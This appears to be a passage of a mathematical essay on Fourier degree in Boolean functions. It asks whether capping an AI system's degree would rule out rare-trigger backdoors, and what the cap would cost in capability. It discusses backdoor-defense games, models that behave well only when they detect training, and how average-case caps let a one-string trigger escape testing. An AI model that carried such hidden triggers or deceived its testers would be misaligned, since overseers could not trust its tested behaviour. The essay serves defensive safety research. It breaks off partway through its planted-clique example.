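# Whether useful cognition requires high-degree interactions among input features

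## What degree measures, and why anyone would want to limit it

In the analysis of Boolean functions, the branch of mathematics that studies functions of bits, the degree of a function is the largest number of inputs it combines in a single term. A function that adds up a separate contribution from each input has degree 1. If the output depends jointly on forty inputs, in a way that no sum of contributions from smaller groups can reproduce, the degree is at least 40. The idea applies to AI systems because any digital input, including a written prompt, is a string of bits.

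People who work on AI safety have a particular reason to care about degree. A system can behave well on nearly every input but badly on a rare trigger, which may be a single input or a very small set of inputs, and testers who sample inputs will almost never hit it. A low-degree system cannot do this, because changing its output on one input also changes its output on many others. A developer who could keep a system's degree low would therefore rule out this kind of hidden behaviour. But useful thinking may need high-degree interactions, in which case limiting degree would also make the system weak.

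### The Fourier expansion

If we write each bit as +1 or -1 instead of 1 or 0, the product of any set of bits gives the set's parity, because it is -1 when an odd number of the bits are -1, and +1 otherwise. With n bits there are 2^n such products, one for each subset, including the empty product, which always equals 1. O'Donnell (2021) proves that every real-valued function of n bits can be written as a weighted sum of these products in exactly one way. This sum is the function's Fourier expansion, and the weights are its Fourier coefficients.

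Existence is proved by construction. For any fixed string a, multiplying together the factors (1 + aᵢxᵢ)/2, one for each bit, gives 1 when x equals a and 0 on every other string. Scaling this by the function's value at a and summing over all 2^n choices of a gives an expression that agrees with the function everywhere. Uniqueness follows because the functions of n bits form a space of 2^n dimensions and the 2^n products of bits are linearly independent. The coefficient on each product is the average, over all inputs, of the function's value times that product.

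The degree of a function is the number of bits in the largest product whose coefficient is not zero. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) uses the same definition in applying this mathematics to the architecture behind current language models. Constants have degree 0, and a function that copies one bit has degree 1. Bun (2022) begins *Spectral Concentration and Learning* with these two examples. A function that reads only k bits has degree at most k, and sometimes less. For example, a switch might output x₂ when x₁ is +1 and x₃ when x₁ is -1. It reads three bits, but the largest products in its expansion, ½(1 + x₁)x₂ + ½(1 - x₁)x₃, contain only two, so its degree is 2.

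Three-bit majority, which outputs whichever value occurs more often, is small enough to work by hand. Majority agrees with x₁ on six of the eight inputs and disagrees on two, so the coefficient on x₁ is (6 - 2)/8 = ½, and likewise for the other two bits. The coefficients on pairs vanish: flipping all three bits reverses the majority but leaves x₁x₂ as it was, so the contributions cancel. Majority matches the triple product only on the two unanimous inputs, which gives (2 - 6)/8 = -½. The constant term is zero because majority is +1 exactly half the time. Hence

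Maj(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) - ½x₁x₂x₃.

When all three bits are +1, the sum contributes 3/2 and the triple term subtracts ½. With two +1s and one -1, the sum contributes only ½ and the triple term adds the other ½. So the degree is 3, but the triple term only adjusts the size of the answer, because the sign of x₁ + x₂ + x₃ already gives the majority in every case.

Three-bit parity is the single term x₁x₂x₃, so it has degree 3. Given any two of the bits, the answer is still equally likely to be 1 or −1, and every polynomial of degree 2 or less has zero correlation with it.

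Degree alone does not distinguish these two functions, so finer measures are needed. The Fourier weight at degree k is the sum of the squared coefficients on products of k bits. It measures how much of the function's variation lies at that degree, except at degree 0, where it reflects only the average output. For a function with outputs of +1 and -1, the weights add up to 1. Average sensitivity is the expected number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone, given a random input. O'Donnell shows that it equals the average degree, weighted by Fourier weight. Majority has weight ¾ at degree 1 and ¼ at degree 3, so its average sensitivity is 1 × ¾ + 3 × ¼ = 3/2. Counting directly gives the same value, because no single flip changes the output on the two unanimous inputs and exactly two do on each of the other six.

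| Function of three bits | Weight at degree 0 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/2 |
| Parity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| AND (+1 only if all bits are +1) | 9/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 1/16 | 3/4 |

AND, in the last row, is a small example of a rare trigger, since it gives the same answer on every input but one. It has the maximum degree for any number of bits, even though its coefficients shrink towards zero as the number grows. On 40 bits, its average sensitivity is 40 × 2^-39, less than one ten-billionth. An exact cap on degree would forbid this function, but a cap that only had to hold on average would allow it.

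### What a cap would buy

*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, gives three practical reasons to worry about rare behaviour. A deployed model runs on far more inputs than it was trained on, so behaviour too rare to show up in training can still occur. The kinds of input may also change, by accident or because an adversary chooses them. And a deceptive model might detect signs that it is in training and behave well only then. Sampling helps little in estimating how likely rare behaviour is. ARC tried to estimate how often small language models produce particular words whose true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in a hundred thousand. With a budget of about 65,000 runs of the model, plain sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero.

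A bound on degree helps the tester. If a polynomial of degree at most d on n bits is not zero everywhere, it is nonzero on at least a 2^-d fraction of all n-bit strings, however large n is.

The proof is by induction on n. Fixing the last bit to +1 and then to -1 gives two functions of n - 1 bits, each covering half of the strings. If neither is zero everywhere, each is nonzero on at least a 2^-d share of its half, so f is nonzero on at least a 2^-d share of the whole. If one is zero everywhere, then f is the other function times a factor of the form (1 ± xₙ)/2. That factor has degree 1, so the other function has degree at most d - 1 and is nonzero on at least a 2^-(d-1) share of its half, which is a 2^-d share of the whole. The bound is tight, because a product of d such factors on different bits has degree d and is nonzero on exactly a 2^-d share of the strings.

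If two systems have degree at most d, their difference does too, so if they differ anywhere, they differ on at least a 2^-d share of inputs. This guarantee is strong for small d but weakens quickly as d grows. For d = 5, the share is one input in 32, and 146 random tests will expose a difference with 99% probability. For d = 20, the same confidence takes nearly five million tests. For d = 40, which is no restriction at all on a 40-bit input, the share is about one in 1.1 trillion, and the same confidence takes about five trillion tests.

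This requires two things of the tester. First, the tester must run uniformly random bit strings as well as realistic text, because the shares are of all bit strings. Nearly all of these are gibberish when read as text, and a 2^-d share of them could in principle include nothing a person would type. Second, the tester must have something to compare the outputs with, either a trusted low-degree system or a rule for spotting bad outputs that does not raise the combined degree of system and rule.

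Requiring an exact degree also limits how many inputs a function can use. O'Donnell proves that a function with outputs of +1 and -1 and degree k depends on at most k × 2^(k-1) of its inputs. By the 2^-d fact, flipping any input that matters must change the output on at least a 2^(1-k) share of strings. Those shares add up to the average sensitivity, which cannot exceed k. A yes-or-no classifier of exact degree 5 could therefore use at most 80 bits of a book-length prompt, or ten characters' worth. This limit does not apply to a system that outputs a real-valued score, since a plain sum over all the inputs has degree 1.

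Restricting the class of functions also matters in formal work on backdoors, which are rare triggers planted on purpose. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) sets up the problem as a game. An attacker picks a distribution over inputs and an honest function from an agreed class. The trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker picks a second function from the same class that differs from the honest one at the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either the honest function with an ordinary random input or the altered function with its trigger, and has to say which. The trigger must be random and drawn after the honest function is chosen. Otherwise the attacker could put the odd behaviour into the "honest" function and remove it in the altered one, and for some classes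 the defender could then do no better than guess.

The attacker has no legal move if the class consists of yes-or-no functions of degree at most d, the inputs are uniform, and ε is below 2^-d. For classes in general, Christiano and colleagues find that a defender with unlimited computing power almost surely wins if and only if ε is small compared with 1 divided by the class's VC dimension (the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of answers). But under standard-looking cryptographic assumptions, no computationally efficient defender can protect the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which is roughly everything a computer can feasibly evaluate.

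Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, remove backdoors without looking for them. Their assumption is about the task rather than the model. The correct labels must lie close to a function built from large Fourier coefficients. The defender queries the suspect model, recovers the large coefficients with known algorithms and builds a clean model from them. Each coefficient is an average over all inputs, so an attacker who alters a share ε of the answers can move it by at most 2ε. The large coefficients therefore survive, and the rebuilt model is essentially the same with or without the backdoor. The method guarantees good accuracy on average, but not the right answer on every input.

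The large-coefficient condition overlaps with low degree but is not equivalent to it. Shallow decision trees, which determine their output from a few yes-or-no tests of the input, have both low degree and large coefficients. The parity of all n bits has the highest possible degree, but its only nonzero coefficient is 1, the largest possible value. So on some tasks, someone could remove backdoors from a model without limiting its degree.

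An analyst can also use low degree as an approximation, without requiring the developer to constrain the model. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe from its internal workings, without waiting for a bad sample. One example it gives of a heuristic is "treat every function as a low-degree polynomial". This approximation gives no guarantee, because it omits whatever a rare trigger adds above the chosen degree.

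### Minsky and Papert's order

In *Perceptrons* (1969), a book about an early kind of neural network, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert asked what a system can do with small groups of inputs. Their machine takes an image made of on-off points and applies simple tests that each use a few points. It then adds up the weighted results and outputs yes if the total passes a threshold. They called the largest number of points that any one test uses the order of the machine. The order of a predicate (a yes-or-no property of images) is the smallest order a machine needs to compute it. They wanted to know which predicates have an order that stays bounded as the image grows.

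To compute parity, which is whether the number of active points is odd or even, at least one test must look at all n points. Shuffling the points doesn't change parity, so averaging a machine of order k over all shuffles gives a machine that still computes it. This average depends only on the number m of active points, and it is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. The polynomial must change sign between each pair of consecutive integers from 0 to n, so it has at least n roots. A polynomial of degree k has at most k roots, so k must be at least n.

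Judging connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece, also requires an order that grows without limit as the image grows. A construction by David Huffman turns parity problems into drawings, so a machine that could judge connectedness could also compute parity. Minsky and Papert also showed that among properties that survive stretching and bending, the only ones of bounded order are those that depend on the Euler number, which is the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes.

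Order is not quite the same as degree. Any test on k points expands into products of at most k bits, so the order of a predicate is the lowest degree of a polynomial whose sign gives the right answer. The final threshold doesn't count toward the order, so majority has order 1. So does AND, which can be computed by adding up the n bits and answering yes only if the total exceeds n - 1. This is a problem for safety, because a machine of the lowest nontrivial order can carry a trigger that fires on only one of the 2^n possible strings. The 2^-d guarantee therefore needs a cap on the degree of the output itself, after any threshold. Low order still helps the defender in the trigger game, because linear threshold functions of n bits have a VC dimension of only n + 1.

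Many readers took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general, though its theorems cover only machines with a single layer of restricted tests. The reviewer H. D. Block complained that it dealt with "a severely limited class of machines", and in 1986 David Rumelhart and colleagues claimed to have overcome its problems with networks of several layers. The theorems are still valid, and the dispute was over which machines they apply to. The same dispute arises over what a modern system would lose under a degree cap.

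### The argument that a cap costs capability

The case against a cap runs as follows.

1. A competitive AI system must do tasks such as exact matching, hashing (turning data into a short, scrambled fingerprint) and long deduction.
2. These tasks have high degree in the system's inputs.
3. The learned component of the system must compute them itself, in one pass from input to output.
4. So a cap on the degree of the learned component forfeits competitiveness.

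The first premise is an empirical claim about what people want from AI systems and what a rival without the cap could offer them. It leaves open how often the exact version of a task comes up, rather than a noisy version in which being right most of the time is enough. The second premise is mathematical once the task and inputs are fixed, and it extends what Minsky and Papert proved about parity and connectedness to more useful tasks. The answer depends on both the task and the inputs. For example, the parity of twenty bits has degree 20 in those bits, but degree 1 if the inputs already include their product.

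The third premise is that the learned component does the work itself and does it in one pass. The first part is false for a system that uses ordinary software to compute a hash. The second is false for a system that writes down intermediate results and reads them back, which may carry out a high-degree computation as a series of low-degree steps. In either case, the degree of the component and the degree of the whole system can differ, so a guarantee about one need not hold for the other.

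## Three meanings of "low-degree", tested on exact string matching

Whether a task has high degree depends on how closely a polynomial must reproduce it. The polynomial may have to be right on every input, close on every input, or right on most inputs. For some tasks these standards require nearly the same degree, but for exact string matching they require degrees n, about √n and zero, respectively.

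The task is to answer yes if an n-bit input equals a fixed string a, and no otherwise. Programs do this when they check a password or search for an account number. If we relabel the bits so that a is all +1s, the task becomes the AND function from the previous section, so it is also the simplest rare trigger. Below, yes counts as 1 and no as 0 unless stated otherwise. This choice affects the coefficients but not the degree.

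### Exact degree

Matching has exact degree n, as AND does. *Degree vs. Approximate Degree and Quantum Implications of Huang's Sensitivity Theorem* (Aaronson, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) points out that a yes-or-no function of n bits has degree below n if and only if it agrees with parity on exactly half of all strings. If a system has degree below n, changing its answer on one string changes the number of agreements by one, so the degree jumps to n. An exact cap anywhere below n therefore forbids adding a one-string trigger to any system that meets the cap. It also forbids harmless exceptions, such as a filter that blocks one particular file.

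### Approximate degree

Nisan and Szegedy (1994), in *On the Degree of Boolean Functions as Real Polynomials*, studied a looser standard called approximate degree. The approximate degree of a yes-or-no function is the smallest degree of a polynomial that stays within 1/3 of the right answer, 0 or 1, on every input. Rounding the polynomial's value to the nearer of 0 and 1 therefore always gives the right answer. Replacing 1/3 with another positive constant below 1/2 changes the degree by at most a constant factor.

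They showed that OR, which outputs yes if at least one bit is on, has approximate degree of order √n. Flipping every input bit and the output turns OR into AND, so the result also holds for matching.

To build the polynomial, let m be the number of positions where the input agrees with a. This count has degree 1 in the bits, so a polynomial of degree k in m has degree at most k in the bits. The polynomial must be near 0 when m is anything from 0 to n - 1, and near 1 when m = n. We can build it from the Chebyshev polynomial Tₖ, which stays between -1 and 1 on the interval from -1 to 1 and has a slope of at least k² beyond 1. So Tₖ(m/(n - 1)) is between -1 and 1 when m is from 0 to n - 1, and at least 1 + k²/(n - 1) when m = n. Dividing by its value at m = n makes the result exactly 1 on a match. If k² is at least 2(n - 1), the divisor is at least 3, so the error elsewhere is at most 1/3. A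 degree of 15 is enough for a string of 100 bits, and 142 is enough for a string of 10,000.

No polynomial can do much better. Averaging a polynomial over all orderings of the bits, as Minsky and Papert did, leaves a polynomial in m alone. This polynomial stays between -1/3 and 4/3 at every whole number from 0 to n, but must rise by at least 1/3 between n - 1 and n. Markov's inequality for polynomials limits how steeply a bounded polynomial of a given degree can rise, and Nisan and Szegedy use it to derive a minimum degree of √(n/6).

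Matching has the largest possible gap between exact and approximate degree, up to a constant factor. Nisan and Szegedy conjectured that exact degree is never more than about the square of approximate degree, but they could prove only an eighth-power bound. Aaronson and colleagues proved the conjecture by building on Hao Huang's 2019 solution of a related problem. Their proof uses a graph in which two strings are joined if they differ in one bit and receive different answers. The exact degree is at most the square of the graph's largest eigenvalue, and that eigenvalue is at most a constant times the approximate degree. For matching, the graph is a star with a at the centre and its n neighbours around it, and its largest eigenvalue is √n.

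This theorem also gives a weaker safety guarantee if a developer caps approximate degree instead of exact degree. Two yes-or-no systems of approximate degree d each have exact degree at most of order d². By the 2^-d fact, if they differ anywhere, they differ on a share of at least 2^-Cd² of all strings, for some constant C. This lower bound shrinks much faster as d grows than the one for exact degree.

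With the Chebyshev construction, a polynomial of degree 142 can single out one string among the 2^10,000 strings of 10,000 bits. Its unrounded score varies by up to 1/3 on many ordinary inputs, which a tester could detect from the score itself but not from the rounded answer. Raising the degree to 1,000 shrinks this variation to less than two millionths, so even a tester who could see the unrounded score would need to measure it very finely to notice.

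### Low degree on average

A function is low-degree on average if nearly all its Fourier weight lies at low degree under a stated distribution of inputs. Suppose the inputs are uniform and the outputs are again +1 and -1, so that the weights add up to 1. Every coefficient of the matching function except the constant term then has size 2^(1-n). There are 2^n - 1 of these, and their squares add up to just under 2^(2-n). For n = 20, that is about 4 in a million, and the rest of the weight is at degree 0.

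By this average-case standard, matching needs only degree zero, because a constant "no" is wrong on only one string in 2^n. But the standard counts errors by how often they occur, so a rare trigger barely affects the result, even if it is dangerous. If a system meets an average-case cap, it will still meet it almost exactly after someone adds such a trigger. If the trigger changes a share ε of the answers, the square root of the weight above any degree rises by at most 2√ε. For a trigger on one string of 40 bits, this is less than two millionths.

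For some functions, a tester could do better by studying the low-degree coefficients themselves. Matching is a linear threshold function, which means it compares a weighted sum of the bits with a cutoff, and C. K. Chow proved in 1961 that the coefficients at degrees 0 and 1 completely identify such a function. But those coefficients have to be exact. Adding a one-string trigger to a constant "no" changes each of them by only 2^(1-n), so a tester who estimated them by sampling would need more runs than there are strings.

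For functions without special structure, even exact values of the low-degree coefficients don't determine the function. Chen (2026), in *Low-Degree Fourier Threshold for Random Boolean Functions*, proves that for almost every yes-or-no function of n bits, another function has identical coefficients at every degree up to slightly below n/2. Each coefficient can take at most 2^n + 1 values, and there are too few coefficients below n/2 to give each of the 2^(2^n) functions a distinct set. Coefficients up to slightly above n/2 do determine the function. Low-degree data therefore cannot certify a system's behaviour unless something else is known about the system. Real systems may not share their low-degree coefficients with another function in this way, since a random function is a poor model of a trained system.

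### Judgements that depend on a whole document

Nisan and Szegedy proved that a yes-or-no function of exact degree d can use at most d × 2^(d-1) inputs. In *An Asymptotically Tight Bound on the Number of Relevant Variables*, Chiarelli, Hatami and Saks (2018) removed the leading factor of d and proved a limit of 6.614 × 2^d.

Nisan and Szegedy measured each input by how often flipping it changes the answer. Chiarelli and colleagues instead give each input a weight of 2^-t, where t is the size of the largest term containing it. In a function of degree d, every input that matters has a weight of at least 2^-d, so a limit on the total weight limits the number of such inputs. To bound the total, they find a set of at most d³ inputs that includes at least one from every term of the highest degree. Fixing those inputs lowers the degree of what remains, so raising the allowed degree from d - 1 to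 d can add at most d³/2^d to the total. These additions have a finite sum over all d.

Wellens (2020) lowered the constant to 4.394 in *Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures*. The 1994 limit is tighter up to degree 8, and the newer limit is tighter from degree 9. Chiarelli and colleagues also construct functions of degree d that use 3 × 2^(d-1) - 2 inputs, so the maximum at degree 5 is between 46 and 80.

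The theorem also implies a minimum degree. A verdict that depends on every bit of a million-bit document (about 125,000 characters) needs a degree of at least 18. This is low enough that a tester could expose a difference between two systems of degree 18 with about 1.2 million random strings. But functions close to this minimum use only a tiny part of any one document, because a few bits determine which other bit they read.

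A judgement needs a much higher degree when changing any one of many parts of the input could reverse it. Consider a contract of 5,000 sentences that is safe to sign, but that could be made unsafe by rewriting any one of them. Block sensitivity is the largest number of separate groups of bits such that, on some particular input, changing any one group alone would reverse the verdict. Here it is at least 5,000. Wellens proves that block sensitivity is at most √(2/3) × d² + 1 for a function of degree d, so an exact judge of such contracts needs a degree of at least 79. A 2^-79 share is about one string in 6 × 10^23, which is too small to help a tester. For approximate degree, Nisan and Szegedy's bound gives a minimum of 29, but a cap on approximate degree already comes with a weaker guarantee.

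These are minimums, and the required degree may be higher. Nisan and Szegedy describe a function built by nesting a degree-2 test of whether three bits are not all equal. With twelve levels of nesting, the function takes 531,441 bits as input, and when all of them are 0, flipping any one reverses the output. Its degree is 4,096, while Wellens's inequality guarantees only that the degree is at least 807.

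So a small exact cap is unrealistic for any system that has to return yes-or-no verdicts on whole documents. An approximate cap is possible, but its degree must be at least roughly the square root of the exact one. It must also grow with input length, because *How Low Can Approximate Degree and Quantum Query Complexity be* (Ambainis and de Wolf, 2012) shows that a function using all n of its inputs has approximate degree of order log n / log log n or more. If unsafe clauses were rare, the contract judge could meet an average-case cap with almost no loss of average accuracy, but it would be useless if it did so by missing those clauses.

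Degree also depends on the unit of input. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and degree in tokens counts how many tokens a term combines. Valyuzhenich (2026), in *An upper bound on the number of relevant variables*, extends the theorem to inputs with q possible values and finds a limit that grows like q^d. A cap on degree is far more permissive in tokens than in bits. A yes-or-no function of degree 2 can use at most four bits, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 the maximum is at least 50,001 tokens, because one token can determine which of 50,000 others the function reads. A cap in tokens also does less to prevent exact matching, because a function of degree 1 in tokens can answer yes to a single word in the vocabulary and no to the rest.

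### Matching one token against another

A language model often has to compare two parts of its input, for example to find where a name occurred earlier. If x and y are tokens written as b bits each, their equality is the product of the b factors (1 + xᵢyᵢ)/2. Expanding this product gives one term for every subset of the b positions, each with coefficient 2^-b. The term for a subset of s positions is a product of 2s bits, so the full set gives the highest degree, 2b. Most subsets contain about half the positions, so the weight centres on degree b.

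For b = 16, enough for a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, the expansion has 65,536 terms and degree 32. About 79% of the weight lies between degrees 12 and 20, and 0.2% lies at degree 4 or below. The high-degree weight hardly matters on uniform inputs, because two random tokens match with probability 1/65,536, so a constant "no" is almost always right.

Matches are much more common in natural text. Roughly one word in twenty in English is "the", so two randomly chosen positions both contain it about once in 400 times, more than 160 times the uniform rate. If the text is about a few people or a particular piece of code, its rarer words repeat too. Always answering "no" then causes frequent mistakes about who did what.

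A small model shows what low-degree terms can recover. Suppose the two tokens match with probability p, with every token equally likely, and otherwise form a random unequal pair. A polynomial of degree 2k can use products of up to k of the agreement bits zᵢ = xᵢyᵢ, and no other terms help. Let N be the number of such products, including the constant, and let M = 2^b. The best polynomial leaves a share c/(p + (1 - p)c) of the variance unexplained, where c = (M - N)/(N(M - 1)). This follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which limits how small a polynomial can be on the non-matching patterns once its value at the match is fixed. For 16-bit tokens, the explained shares are:

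| How often the tokens match | Degree 0 | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 8 | Degree 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 65,536 (uniform inputs) | 0 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 3.8% | 60% |
| 1 in 400 | 0 | 4% | 25% | 87% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 20 | 0 | 44% | 87% | 99% | over 99.9% |

When matches are frequent, ignoring equality causes more errors, but a low-degree approximation is also more useful. Random unequal tokens agree on about 8 of their 16 bits and equal tokens agree on all 16, so a count of agreeing bits, which has degree 2, carries a good deal of information. The approximation is worst on near misses. If the codes for "1998" and "1999" differ in a single bit, a model relying on a low-degree score will confuse them, and a user asking for a date needs them kept apart. The degree required depends on the coding, since a model that has learned a separate feature for each token can test equality at degree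 2 in those features.

### Lookup and copying

Reading an entry from a table needs only low degree, even though any of the entries might matter, and Nisan and Szegedy use it as their example of this. Let k bits give an address and let 2^k further bits hold the data. The output is the data bit at that address. Ambainis and de Wolf write this as a sum over all addresses, in which each term tests whether the k address bits match one address and multiplies the result by the data bit stored there. No term combines more than k + 1 bits. With k = 20, the function can return any of 1,048,576 data bits, and its degree is 21.

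Allowing errors does not lower this degree. If each data bit is set to w or -w, where w is one extra bit and the sign is the parity of that entry's address, the lookup returns the parity of the k address bits and w. Parity of k + 1 bits has approximate degree k + 1, because polynomials of lower degree have no correlation with it. On uniform inputs, the Fourier weight of lookup is centred on degree 1 + k/2. Lookup is therefore low-degree by all three standards only because k is small compared with the size of the table.

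To copy from context, a model can find earlier occurrences of the current token and output whatever came next. This can be computed by multiplying the equality test at each earlier position by a bit of the following token, then summing over positions. With 16-bit tokens, every term combines at most 33 bits, or three tokens, however long the context is. The sum is a vote among the earlier occurrences. Requiring the most recent occurrence would raise the degree, because each term would also have to check that no later position matches. Matching a longer passage would raise it too. For example, matching ten tokens and copying the next has degree 21 in tokens and up to 321 in bits.

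Copying a document also requires a much lower degree than checking the copy. When a system reproduces a document whose position in the input it knows, each output token depends on only one input token, so it is a function of degree 1 in tokens. Deciding whether two n-bit documents are identical is a yes-or-no function of degree 2n. A low-degree system could therefore reproduce a contract perfectly but be unable to certify that two contracts are the same.

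Transformers retrieve information by attention, in which each position scores the other positions and takes in a weighted mixture of their contents. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* analyses an idealised attention layer with random weights and very many dimensions, where each position ends up reading from a single other position. The paper then adds noise to all the inputs at once and examines how well the noisy output correlates with the clean one. This correlation is proportional to the correlation between the clean and noisy inputs, multiplied by the probability that the layer still reads from the same position. Noise can therefore disrupt retrieval by corrupting the content or by making the layer read from the wrong position. A lookup can fail in the same two ways, and the address part accounts for all its terms above degree 1.

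The same paper measured how strongly each token affects the output of trained models on 256-token sequences. In GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma-2B, only five to ten tokens each carried at least a tenth of the total influence, so together they carried at least half of it. The first and last tokens had the most influence, but every token had some.

The paper also uses the models' stability under noise to bound the weight at high degree. If the noisy inputs keep a correlation of ρ with the originals and the output loses at most a share δ of its correlation, the weight at degree T or above is at most δ/(1 - ρ^T), because noise multiplies a term of degree T by ρ^T. For T = 15, the bounds were no more than about 2% for BERT, RoBERTa and Gemma, and 0.05% for GPT-2.

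These figures suggest that trained language models are low-degree on average, but they do not rule out exact matching. They measure behaviour under random noise, where long matches almost never occur, and copying based on one matching token has only degree 3 in tokens. A system could have nearly all its weight below degree 15 and still copy names reliably or respond to a trigger string.

### Four functions compared

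For odd n, majority has exact degree n, and its approximate degree is also of order n. Its approximate degree is higher than that of matching because majority jumps in the middle of the interval, while matching jumps at an end. A polynomial of degree k that stays between -1 and 1 on the interval [-1, 1] can reach a slope of k² at the ends but only about k in the middle. On average, though, majority is close to low-degree. Its coefficient on each single bit is about √(2/(πn)), so for large n the n single-bit terms together carry about 2/π of the weight. Parity has all its weight on the product of all n bits, so it is high-degree in all three senses.

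| Function | Exact degree | Approximate degree | Fourier weight on uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a fixed n-bit string | n | Order √n | All but about 2^(2-n) at degree 0 |
| Majority of n bits, n odd | n | Order n | About 64% at degree 1 for large n |
| Lookup with k address bits and 2^k data bits | k + 1 | k + 1 | Between degrees 1 and k + 1, centred on 1 + k/2 |
| Parity of n bits | n | n | All at degree n |

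## Noisy evidence and statistical inference: where low-degree terms are enough

Much human judgement starts from unreliable evidence, such as a blurred photograph, a medical test or a witness's memory. High-degree terms help little here, because every extra input in a product is another chance for an error to reverse its sign. This is the best general argument that a low-degree system could think well.

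### What noise does to a product of bits

Suppose the facts a reasoner cares about are n independent bits, each equally likely to be +1 or -1. The reasoner sees one noisy reading of each bit. Each reading has correlation ρ with the true bit, so it is right with probability (1 + ρ)/2, and errors are independent across bits. With ρ = 0.9, 5% of readings are wrong on average.

Suppose the reasoner wants to estimate the product of k of the true bits. Given the readings, the expected value of each true bit is ρ times its reading. Because the errors are independent, the expected value of the product is ρ^k times the product of the k readings, and no other estimate has a smaller mean squared error. This estimate has variance ρ^(2k) and the true product has variance 1, so the readings explain a fraction ρ^(2k) of the product's variance.

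For ρ = 0.9 and k = 2, the share is 0.9^4, or about 66%. For k = 50 it is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%, and someone who guesses the parity of the fifty bits from the readings will be right 50.26% of the time.

| Correlation ρ | Readings that are wrong | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 6% | 0.0001% | Effectively 0 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 81% | 66% | 12% | 0.003% |
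| 0.99 | 0.5% | 98% | 96% | 82% | 37% |
| 1 | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Most questions involve many products. To estimate any function of the true bits, the reasoner takes its Fourier expansion, replaces the bits with the readings and multiplies each term of degree k by ρ^k. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* uses the same damping to bound high-degree weight. At ρ = 0.9, the terms of degree 22 and above together explain less than 1% of the function's variance, regardless of the number of readings.

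A reasoner with only one such reading of each bit therefore loses almost nothing by ignoring high-degree terms. Redundant readings can make those terms useful again. If the reasoner takes three separate readings of each bit and goes with the majority, the error rate falls from 5% to about 0.7%, and the explained share for a product of fifty bits rises from 0.003% to about 23%. The resulting estimate has degree 150 in the raw readings, since each majority has degree 3.

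The errors must also be independent. If a single fault flips two readings, their product is still correct even though neither reading can be trusted. For example, when the lighting in a photograph is unknown, we learn little about the object from the brightness of one pixel, but we can learn a lot by comparing it with its neighbour.

Noise also doesn't stop a system from having high-degree terms. A blurred photograph stored in a file is an exact string of bits, and a rare trigger can respond to that string. A degree cap would barely reduce performance on tasks like these, but the developer would still have to impose it.

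### Adding up weak clues

Degree 1 is enough when the clues are independent once we know the answer. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds by one factor per clue, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per clue. A doctor weighing ten symptoms that meet this condition could rank the possible diagnoses by such sums without considering the symptoms jointly.

*Public-Key Encryption, Local Pseudorandom Generators, and the Low-Degree Method* (Bogdanov, Kothari and Rosen, 2023) works through the simple case of telling n fair random ±1 bits from n slightly biased ones, each with mean ε instead of 0. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under the biased source divided by its probability under the fair one, is the product of the factors (1 + εxᵢ). Expanding it gives terms of every degree up to n. But its value depends only on the total of the bits, so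 comparing the total with a cutoff works as well as any test. With 10,000 bits that are each +1 with probability 51.5%, the expected total is three standard deviations from that of a fair source.

The total has degree 1, so limiting the degree of the system's score would do no harm here. But an exact limit on the degree of the verdict after the cutoff could rule out the test, as it would rule out majority.

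### The low-degree framework

Clues often interact, and then a simple sum may not be enough. Average-case complexity, the study of how hard problems are on typical random inputs, offers a way to ask what degree is needed. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) surveys this approach, known as the low-degree framework.

In a detection task, the data come either from a null distribution, which is pure noise, or from a planted distribution, which contains a hidden structure. For each polynomial of degree at most D, we take the difference between its average values under the two distributions and divide it by the polynomial's standard deviation under the null. The degree-D advantage is the largest of these ratios. If it stays bounded as the problem grows, researchers consider polynomials of degree at most D to have failed. For an estimation task, they use the smallest mean squared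 error that such a polynomial can achieve when predicting the hidden quantity.

A polynomial of fixed degree D in N inputs has at most about N^D terms, so a computer can evaluate it in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The framework's hypothesis is that when low-degree polynomials fail at a task of this kind, every efficient algorithm fails too. If that were true, a system limited to low-degree polynomials could solve any of these tasks that an efficient algorithm can solve.

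### Finding a hidden clique

The planted clique problem is a standard example. Suppose there are 10,000 people, and a fair coin toss for each pair decides whether they know each other. In the planted version, someone then picks k people at random and makes them all know each other, forming a clique. The input has about 50 million bits, one for each pair, and the task is to decide whether someone planted a clique.

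With unlimited computing time, a clique of 30 is easy to detect. The largest clique in a random network of n people has only about 2 log₂ n members. The expected number of 30-person cliques in the purely random network is less than 10^-43, so finding one shows that a clique was planted. But no known polynomial-time algorithm can detect a planted clique much smaller than √n, which is 100 here.

The simplest test counts the acquainted pairs, and this count is a degree-1 polynomial. Planting a clique adds about k²/4 pairs on average, while the count in a random network has a standard deviation of about n/√8. The extra pairs therefore stand out only if k is well above √n.

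A degree-3 test looks at every group of three people and multiplies their three bits, where +1 means that a pair is acquainted. If all three people are in the clique, the product is always +1. Otherwise it averages zero. Adding up the products over all groups gives a total that also rises when there is a clique. For 10,000 people, the clique moves the two totals by the following numbers of standard deviations:

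| Clique size | Pairs (degree 1) | Groups of three (degree 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 6.3 | 10.9 |

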